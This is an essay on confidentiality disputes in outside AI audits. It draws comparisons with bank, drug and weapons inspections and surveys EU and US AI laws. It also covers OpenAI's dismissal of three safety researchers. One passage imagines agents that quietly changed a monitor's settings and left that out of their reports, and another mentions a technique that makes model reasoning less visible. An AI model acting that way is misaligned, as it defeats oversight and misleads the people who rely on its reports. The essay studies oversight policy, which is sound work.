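Examining 20 runs raises the chance to 79%. If only one run has the problem, the chance is 20% with the smaller sample and 40% with 20 runs. Selective access is therefore better at finding common faults than rare ones, and a single bad run could matter a great deal in a frontier model.

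The penalties for weapons inspectors who leak are fairly weak. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW can dismiss staff for a breach, and in serious cases its head can lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. States protect their secrets mainly by limiting what inspectors see and by rejecting individual inspectors in advance.

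Governments have had reason to be careful about admitting inspectors. In January 1999, US newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the United Nations body inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The UN replaced UNSCOM later that year. A Chinese developer asked to admit American auditors, or an American developer asked to admit Chinese ones, might reasonably cite this case.

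### Source code in locked rooms

Source code, like model weights, can be stolen in full by copying it. US courts nonetheless make companies show it to their opponents in lawsuits, under protective orders that limit who may read it and how. Under the model protective order for patent cases in the federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, reviewers read the code in a secured room on a computer with no internet connection. They may not copy it to another device, and can request printouts only of the limited portions they need. The owner learns the names of the other side's experts in advance and can object to them. A judge settles any dispute and can punish violations.

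OpenAI has accepted similar conditions in lawsuits against it. In 2024 it agreed that lawyers for a group of authors could inspect its training data on a secured computer at its San Francisco office. In a related case, lawyers for *The New York Times* searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. They told the court that they lost a good deal of work in November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased search results from one of the machines. Auditors who work on a developer's systems run the same risk, and should be able to keep backups of their findings that the developer can't delete.

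A secured room doesn't protect a secret once it appears in a report. During a patent case between Apple and Samsung, one of Samsung's law firms failed to black out all the terms of Apple's confidential licences in an expert's report, and Samsung employees got access to the report. The court ordered the firm to pay about $2 million towards the legal costs of Apple and Nokia, whose licence terms were among those exposed.

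Britain tried a permanent version of code review. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the equipment Huawei sold to British networks, including the source code. The company owned the centre and employed the staff. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw their work and published annual reports, and outside accountants checked the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

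The staff could read the code but had trouble confirming that British networks were running it, because Huawei's process for turning source code into working software did not give consistent results. An AI auditor has the same trouble showing that the model it tested is the one the company uses. In 2019 the board criticised Huawei's engineering and said it could offer only limited assurance that the long-term risks to national security were manageable.

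Even inspectors on a company's payroll can therefore produce an unwelcome report, provided the company does not control what the public reads. But the centre could not settle every concern by reviewing existing code. In 2020 the British government ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new US sanctions had disrupted its supply of chips.

### Breaches and leaks at regulators

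The OCC learned on 11 February 2025 that an administrative account was interacting strangely with its employees' mailboxes. The OCC says it confirmed the intrusion and cut off the access the next day (OCC, 2025). By then the attackers had been reading its email for about 21 months. Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg, reported that the breach affected more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails.

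The OCC told the public on 26 February. In a letter to the US Treasury, SIFMA (2025) and three other trade groups noted that this first notice mentioned "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". But on 8 April the OCC told Congress that the emails had included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, partly blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The trade groups complained that the OCC had taken much longer to inform banks than the 36 hours banks get to report their own incidents.

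In response, JPMorgan and BNY stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi continued as before because it had not been sending classified information by email. The banks' dispute with the OCC was mainly about how to transfer and store the material, and none of them is known to have asked for examinations to end.

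In their letter, the trade groups asked to keep sensitive data on the banks' own systems, where examiners could read it on site or on computers that limited copying and printing. They argued that regulators' systems attract attackers because those systems hold secrets from many companies. An auditor that works for several AI developers is a similar target.

The three main federal bank regulators accepted much of this in July 2026. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), the process works as follows:

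1. The bank identifies requested material that it considers highly sensitive, such as penetration test results, network diagrams or succession plans.
2. Examiners discuss it with the bank, then decide whether it qualifies and how to protect it.
3. They may read it on site or on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version.
4. A bank that disagrees can take its concern to its main federal regulator.
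5. If examiners later need a copy for their records, they can obtain one with their superiors' approval.

The Federal bank regulatory agencies (2026) said they would have access to highly sensitive information at all times during an examination. They also promised to notify affected banks of a serious compromise within 72 hours of establishing that it had probably happened and whom it affected.

SIFMA says banks should not share their most sensitive security data externally at all, including penetration test results. It also argues that the harm from a leaked succession plan outweighs any examiner's need to know. Some banks already decline to hand over certain files. Banks therefore raise both the security and trade-secret objections, sometimes as strongly as AI developers do. The regulators agreed to change how they read the most sensitive material, but kept the power to demand it.

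Medicines regulators have had a serious breach too. On 9 December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, which reviews drugs for the European Union, disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. Some of these appeared online in January 2021, and the agency said the attackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Stolen audit records could cause similar trouble if someone edited them to make a model look safer or more dangerous. The breach did not stop the review, and the agency recommended the vaccine 12 days after disclosing the attack.

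A leak from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is closer to what AI developers fear from auditors who change jobs. Rohit Bansal, a former examiner there, joined Goldman Sachs in 2014 and obtained confidential documents from Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed. The documents helped Goldman advise a bank that Bansal had supervised. The one-year rule for senior examiners wouldn't have prevented this, because it restricts work for the examined bank, and Bansal had joined the bank's adviser.

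Goldman fired Bansal, and the New York Fed fired Gross. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and neither went to prison. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. These penalties probably did more than the men's sentences to make other banks careful about what new employees bring with them. For AI developers, too, the threat of a large penalty against the company that receives a secret may deter leaks better than a penalty against an auditor who could never pay for the loss.

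### Where the comparison with AI audits holds and where it breaks

These cases show that inspection and secrecy are compatible. Regulators have examined competing companies for decades, and the companies have kept investing in new products. The breaches led to changes in procedure, but inspections continued. The safeguards are familiar to AI developers, who already use company laptops, secured rooms and redaction.

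The table compares the people involved and their powers, where the differences are larger.

| Inspection | Who employs the inspectors | If the inspected party refuses | Who settles disputes over access | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examination | A federal agency | It breaks the law | The agency, with a route for appeals | Very little about any one bank |
| US drug review | A federal agency | It can't sell the drug | The agency, and ultimately the courts | The reviewers' reasoning, without trade secrets |
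| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | An international organisation | The state breaks the treaty | Inspectors and the state negotiate on site; member states judge the result | What member states agree to release |
| Court-ordered code review | The opposing side in a lawsuit | The court can punish it | A judge | What emerges in court |
| Huawei's UK centre | Huawei | Britain could restrict its equipment | A board chaired by a British official | An annual report |
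| METR at Anthropic | A private nonprofit | The audit becomes narrower or ends | Anthropic and METR, under their agreement | METR's conclusions, after any redactions |

Legal authority probably matters most. A bank that doubts the security of its regulator's email can argue about how examiners read a file, but it can't dismiss them. It can also appeal, through a process covered in the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018). An AI developer with the same worry can reduce the scope of the audit, as Apollo Research says OpenAI did, and the auditor's main remedy is to complain publicly. Brundage and colleagues note that access to non-public information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They recommend standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a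 favourable auditor.

State employment also helps inspectors stay independent. Banks' fees pay for much of the OCC's work, but no bank can stop paying because it dislikes a finding. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but still depends on Anthropic to invite it back. Huawei's centre suggests a partial remedy in which the developer pays for the audit and provides the building, while an outside board chooses the auditors and approves the report.

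The bank comparison is a poor argument for heavy redaction. Examiners can keep their findings secret because their agency can order a bank to fix a problem, fine it or remove its managers. METR has no such powers over Anthropic and can influence it only by persuading it or by telling others what it found. A developer that wants its auditors to be as discreet as bank examiners should be willing to give them, or a public body that receives their full reports, some of an examiner's power.

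Bank and drug inspectors also have more settled standards to apply than AI auditors do. A reader who can't see a bank's loan files still knows roughly what the examiner was measuring. Alignment has no such standard, so readers lose more when an AI auditor's evidence is secret.

Government inspectors aren't clearly more secure than private auditors. Intruders read the OCC's email for 21 months, even though it is a large agency with legal powers and criminal penalties behind it. METR, a much smaller organisation, took three weeks to notice that its key had been stolen. The two attacks were too different to compare fairly, but they give no reason to assume that an official inspector is harder to hack. A small auditor may hold less data, but it also has fewer people to defend it.

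Differences in how long secrets last partly favour auditors. A one-year wait before joining a rival removes nearly two-thirds of the risk from a training method that rivals would take 12 months, on average, to discover. If a drug maker's manufacturing process would take them ten years, the share of the risk that the same wait removes is only

1 − e^(−1/10) = 10%.

But a training method that loses value so quickly is worth most around the time of the audit, and an intruder who reads an auditor's email as it arrives gets each secret while it is still valuable.

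Weights are the hardest item to fit into the comparison. After the OCC breach, a bank whose penetration test results had leaked could fix the weaknesses they described, but a developer can't stop a stolen copy of its model from working. Nuclear weapon designs are a better parallel, since a state can't take back a design that another country has learned. Weapons inspectors accept pipes, sealed containers and red or green lights, and they don't get a copy of the design. AI auditors can get much closer to the weights by running their own analyses on the developer's servers, and still leave without a copy. Training records and internal logs are more like a drug application, which trained reviewers read in full under a duty of secrecy.

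## What AI laws say about access and confidentiality

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand access to a frontier developer's model, and a developer that refuses can be fined. This gives the office some of the power over developers that bank regulators have over banks. US law is much weaker on access. California and New York regulate what developers publish and report to the state, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments, and the first state requirement for outside audits does not begin until 2028.

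### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can start by asking developers for documents. According to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission may request the records that the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying.

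If that isn't enough, the Office can examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation only if the documents were insufficient to check compliance or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale harm across the Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline. The article has no exception for trade secrets. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, and the EU's amendments to other parts of the Act this summer left it unchanged.

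Developers must comply with these requests or face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. Each decision specifies the means and conditions of access, so access to weights need not mean receiving a copy. The Commission, rather than the developer, chooses whether to work on the developer's servers, as bank examiners now do with the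 most sensitive files.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This would allow the surprise tests that company laptops rule out. But these logs are also one of the main ways to notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's account, so a developer could reasonably object to switching them all off. Keeping a log that only the Commission can read would address most of that concern.

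### Who keeps the secrets, and who rules on them

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which the most sensitive information goes to the narrowest audience. Authorities get confidential material, while the public gets items such as a summary of the training data. A duty of secrecy on the people who read the confidential material therefore protects the developer. Article 78 places that duty on the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act, and it expressly covers trade secrets and source code.

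Experts the Commission appoints have the same duty. They must also follow the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which still applies after their work ends. The Commission must assess their information security before appointing them and can dismiss them if they fail to maintain it. A developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

The rules on independence may exclude some of the best-qualified people. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have current agreements with developers. These ties do not automatically bar them, but the Commission will have to weigh the ties against their experience.

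Secrecy claims become a formal dispute when the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. By then the Commission already has the documents, and the question is who else may read them. The process works as follows:

1. The Commission asks the developer to mark the passages it considers secret, and can set a deadline for justifying each claim.
2. It can also require a redacted version, with a short description of each passage the developer removed.
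3. If the developer doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
4. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it gives the developer a week to object.
5. If the developer objects, the Commission may order disclosure in a reasoned decision, which takes effect at least a week after it notifies the developer. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

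Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies could obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic features of their systems were proprietary. Requiring companies to defend each passage separately should discourage such exaggerated claims, because they will find it harder to label a whole archive secret.

The process carries some risk for developers too. If the Commission's case against one company relies on documents from a rival, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read them in full. These advisers must be named to the Commission in advance and may not show the documents to their client. Any who go to work for the client or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must report it and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold or redact a document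 if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the accused company's need for it.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Office can evaluate only a few models itself. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, asks developers to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

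Under that chapter, signatories have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators should get adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, access includes activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect confidential business information.

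After release, signatories give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access for further research. They promise not to train models on those tests without permission, and not to take legal action over published findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as reporting vulnerabilities responsibly.

The Code thus supports white-box access more explicitly than any US law does. But the developer judges first what is "adequate" and "appropriate". The Code mostly describes access to models and does not list internal logs or staff interviews. Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without redactions. Where they have to publish these documents, they can publish summaries that leave out sensitive commercial information.

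### Redactions in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model.

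The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that it involved none. However, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so putting a promise of access in the framework makes it more binding. The company can still withdraw the promise by amending the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

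Under SB 53, a developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law therefore recognises both the security and trade-secret objections, but only as grounds for withholding information from the public.

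No official approves redactions in advance. If the state's Attorney General later sued, a judge could decide whether the redaction was necessary, and the original should still exist because of the five-year rule. The rule covers only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law. It does not seem to cover an auditor's own report, so when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment, METR's right to tell readers about the removal came from its agreement with the company.

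New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows redactions on the same grounds, with the same duty to describe what is missing and the same five-year period. An early version would have required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped that requirement.

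The two states differ more in how they treat confidential reports. Both require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and both exempt these summaries from public records requests. In California, developers send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, they will send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, and that office must agree to any other schedule. The New York office can also write rules requiring further reporting, so it could eventually ask for more than a summary.

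The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum would be

0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion,

or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. A developer protecting a training method worth tens of millions of dollars might find it cheaper to risk the Californian penalty than to publish the method, though it would also have to consider the bad publicity.

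### State audit laws that have not yet taken effect

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins notes that the audit requirement starts a year later. The auditor will check whether the company complies with the law, a narrower question than whether its models are misaligned. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without examining a model's activations.

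California has started to regulate auditors instead. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. These are assessments of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply to a voluntary alignment audit like METR's. De Boer emphasises in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that no models are being audited under either law yet.

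OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. Registration could eventually ease the security objection if the state required auditors to protect what they learn, since developers would no longer have to negotiate those protections from scratch.

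### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
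- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

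The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, but not a fine.

Neither the four layers nor the five commitments specify what the auditor may see, what the company may redact or who settles a disagreement. A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who reads only summaries. An auditor can hardly assess whether controls on alignment are effective without some access to internal records. The accord therefore gives auditors a good argument for requesting those records, but no right to see them.

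A separate federal framework addresses secrecy. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The government can examine a model for up to a month. Goryachev reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) that the version completed in August includes requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and protection for intellectual property. However, the framework covers government testing for national security risks and does not apply to private auditors.

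### One disputed log under each set of rules

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer has a log of 900,000 tasks its AI agents carried out inside the company. In six of them, an agent changed a monitor's settings and left that step out of its report to staff. The developer says the whole log is a trade secret because it shows which parts of its research the company has automated.

In the EU, the AI Office could request the log if it needed it to assess compliance. The developer could not justify a refusal by calling the log a trade secret, but it could ask that officials read it on the developer's premises. The developer's better argument would be that the AI Act doesn't cover the model. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and its preamble also makes an exception for some purely internal uses. That argument would probably fail if the agents ran on a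 model that the developer also sold in Europe, but it might succeed if they ran on an unreleased model, which is the kind an auditor would most want to examine.

California would probably receive a summary of the company's own risk assessment, not the log. The company would have to decide whether the six cases amounted to a critical safety incident. The definition includes deception by a model against its developer to subvert monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the company decided that the cases qualified, it would have 15 days to send the state a short description. Otherwise, people outside the company might never learn of them.

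An employee could change that by alerting the Attorney General. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop staff who assess these risks from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An embedded auditor employed by another organisation would probably not qualify for this protection, although federal trade secret law separately protects people who report a suspected violation of law to the government in confidence. Once alerted, the Attorney General could demand the log through a subpoena or a lawsuit, and a judge would rule on the company's secrecy claim.

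New York's law would treat the log much the same way, except that the company would have only 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The law has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers.

Under the White House Accord, the external auditor would see the log only if the contract allowed it. An auditor with terms like METR's at Anthropic might read all 900,000 entries and still have to redact the description of the six cases. The board committee might hear about the cases, but its members have a duty to the company and could agree that the log should stay secret.

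| Rules | Status in March 2027 | Who could read the log | Who would rule on the secrecy claim | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | AI Office staff and appointed experts, if the Act covers the model | The Commission, then the EU's courts | Possibly a decision with the secrets removed |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators, if the developer agrees | The developer at first; the AI Office can review whether it followed the Code | At most a summary |
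| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody outside, unless the state goes to court | The developer at first, then a judge | At most anonymous, combined figures on incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force | Nobody outside, unless the state goes to court or writes new rules | The developer at first, then a judge | The same kind of figures, from 2028 |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Starts in January 2028 | No auditor yet | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
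| White House Accord | Voluntary | An external auditor, if the contract allows it | The developer, within the limits of the contract | Whatever the contract lets the auditor publish |

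## How to tell a well-founded objection from unwillingness to be checked

Outside the European Union, a developer usually decides for itself whether something is too sensitive for an auditor to see or publish. Critics suspect that some developers refuse because they don't want anyone to check them. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether this is true, because the developer has often withheld the evidence they would need.

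### The argument that secrecy is a pretext

The argument has three premises:

1. A developer gains from secrecy even if nobody could use the information to do harm, because secrecy also hides mistakes, broken promises and bad test results.
2. The developer judges its own claim to secrecy, since outsiders can't see what it is protecting.
3. Refusing costs the developer little. No US law yet in force requires it to admit an alignment auditor, and few customers would notice that an audit was missing.

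If all three premises are true, a developer would probably object whether or not the access was dangerous, so the objection by itself is weak evidence of danger. The premises fit the United States fairly well but Europe less well, because the Commission can reject a secrecy claim and fine a developer that refuses access. A developer that has publicly promised access also has more to lose by refusing, because people may stop believing its other promises.

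A company's motive for objecting can't show that the objection is false, though some critics conclude that it does. A company with a training method worth hundreds of millions of dollars has a strong motive to keep it secret and also a good reason to. Auditors have motives too, since more access brings them better findings, more influence and perhaps more funding, but they may still need that access.

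A refusal tells outsiders more when an honest developer could easily have said yes. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. A developer with a problem to hide would refuse a request 90% of the time, and one with nothing to hide except valuable secrets would refuse 60% of the time. After a refusal, the chance that the developer is hiding a problem is

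(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%,

which is not much higher than before. Now suppose the auditor offers to read the material on the developer's premises, under terms that remove most of the commercial risk. An honest developer might then refuse only 10% of the time, while one with a problem to hide would refuse as often as ever. A refusal would now raise the chance to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

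The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an auditor should propose the safest workable form of access before concluding anything from a refusal.

### Older disputes over secrecy

Defendants in New Jersey drunk-driving cases asked to inspect the source code of the Alcotest 7110, the breath-test machine used against them. Its manufacturer, Draeger, treated the code as a trade secret. Two outside firms examined it in 2007, after the dispute had reached the state's Supreme Court, and found a fault that could produce a wrong result in the rare cases when a driver gave more than two breath samples. In 2008 the court ruled that the machine's results were reliable enough to use as evidence, but it required a correction for those cases. Draeger may not have known about the fault, so its objection was not necessarily a pretext, but its secrecy kept others from finding the fault sooner.

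New York City's forensic laboratory also refused to release the source code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program it had written to assess whether a suspect contributed to a mixed DNA sample. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read the code. Adams found that in certain cases the program discarded some of the genetic data, a step the laboratory had left out of its published account of the method. The laboratory stood by its results. As a public body, it had much less to lose from disclosure than Draeger did, which makes its refusal harder to justify.

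Theranos, a blood-testing company, comes closest to a clear case of pretext. It cited trade secrets when outside scientists asked for evidence that its devices worked. In late 2015 federal inspectors, who did not need the company's permission, examined its California laboratory and found failings that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own devices, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

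But a company that has often misled the public can still have a valid trade-secret objection. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists. The companies, which had misled the public about smoking for decades, objected that rivals could copy their blends. In 2002 a federal appeals court agreed that the law would destroy valuable trade secrets without compensation. Since 2009, however, another law has required the companies to give such lists to the Food and Drug Administration, which must protect the trade secrets in them. The objection therefore justified keeping the lists from the public but not from a regulator.

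These cases can't show how often secrecy claims are pretexts, because disputes tend to become famous when an inspection finds something. In all four, though, the dispute was settled only when a court or regulator had the power to overrule the company.

### Five tests for an objection

Outsiders can put five questions to an objection without seeing the secret or guessing at anyone's motives.

One test is whether the developer explains how the access could cause harm. For example, a developer might say that activations from every layer would let someone solve for the weights. An auditor can check whether that is plausible and suggest a fix, such as returning summary statistics. If the developer says only that the material is sensitive, the auditor has nothing to check or fix. If the explanation would itself reveal the secret, the developer can give it to the auditor in confidence.

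One test is whether the developer applies the same access rules to contractors and cloud hosts as it does to auditors. How a company treats its secrets in ordinary business is better evidence of what it fears than what it tells an auditor. If a data supplier with weaker security than the auditor can already read the same transcripts, fear of theft is probably not the main reason for keeping the auditor out. The developer should be able to explain why it treats the two differently. It may have a legitimate reason, such as being unable to work without the supplier, or the fact that suppliers don't publish reports on what they find.

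A developer that objects only to the method should also be willing to offer a safer substitute. Brazil reached such a settlement with nuclear inspectors, who agreed to check the pipes around centrifuges they could not see. The substitute has to let the auditor answer the original question. Google suggested input/output auditing in place of access to source code, but an auditor could not learn what training had rewarded from any amount of it. If the secret is itself the evidence, there may be no substitute, and the two sides have to argue about who may read it.

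One test is whether the developer lets the auditor disclose the refusal. Knowing that a developer refused a request rarely helps a thief or a rival, so the developer has little honest reason to hide it. If auditors can't mention refusals, readers may mistake a narrow audit for a complete one. Disclosure also increases the consequences of refusing, which weakens the premise that developers can refuse with little consequence.

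The last test is whether someone neutral can rule on the objection. A developer that is sure of its claim should have little to fear from a judge or arbitrator who reads the material in confidence. New Jersey's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge to hear the technical evidence about the Alcotest, a breath-testing device. The United States has no public body that does this for voluntary AI audits, and developers aren't solely to blame for that. But a developer and an auditor could name an arbitrator in their contract.

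A developer can fail some of these tests and still be right. An objection is more likely to be sincere and correct if the developer names a route by which secrets could leak, treats contractors the same way as auditors, and offers a substitute for the access it refuses. Disclosure and a neutral ruling matter because without them nobody may ever find out that an objection was false.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

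The most bitter secrecy dispute of 2026 concerned people at OpenAI who worked with outside safety organisations. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

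On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The technique reportedly improved performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

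OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. It also had another reason to worry about leaks, because police had arrested an OpenAI engineer a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal.

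When news of the dismissals broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A spokesperson later alleged a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. On 9 October the company called the alleged misconduct "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it never dismisses anyone for that.

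Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a very different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they were not the source of the article and did not know who was. They added that they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

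The three described three different situations:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contacts, which the company was still writing during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
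- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She says she had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

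OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to Forlini. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI also did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken. Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either account.

Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives took up the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

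OpenAI's complaint describes a plausible route to harm. A researcher could give away a model design in a short message, and a disappearing message would leave no trace. But people commonly use disappearing messages for privacy, and the deleted messages may have included evidence that would have cleared the researchers. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information or the rule. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals for legal reasons, so its silence is only weak evidence of a pretext.

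In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two similar disputes could mean that OpenAI punishes staff who talk to outside safety experts, or that it enforces its secrecy rules consistently. To tell which, we would need to know how it treats staff who share similar information with contractors or business partners.

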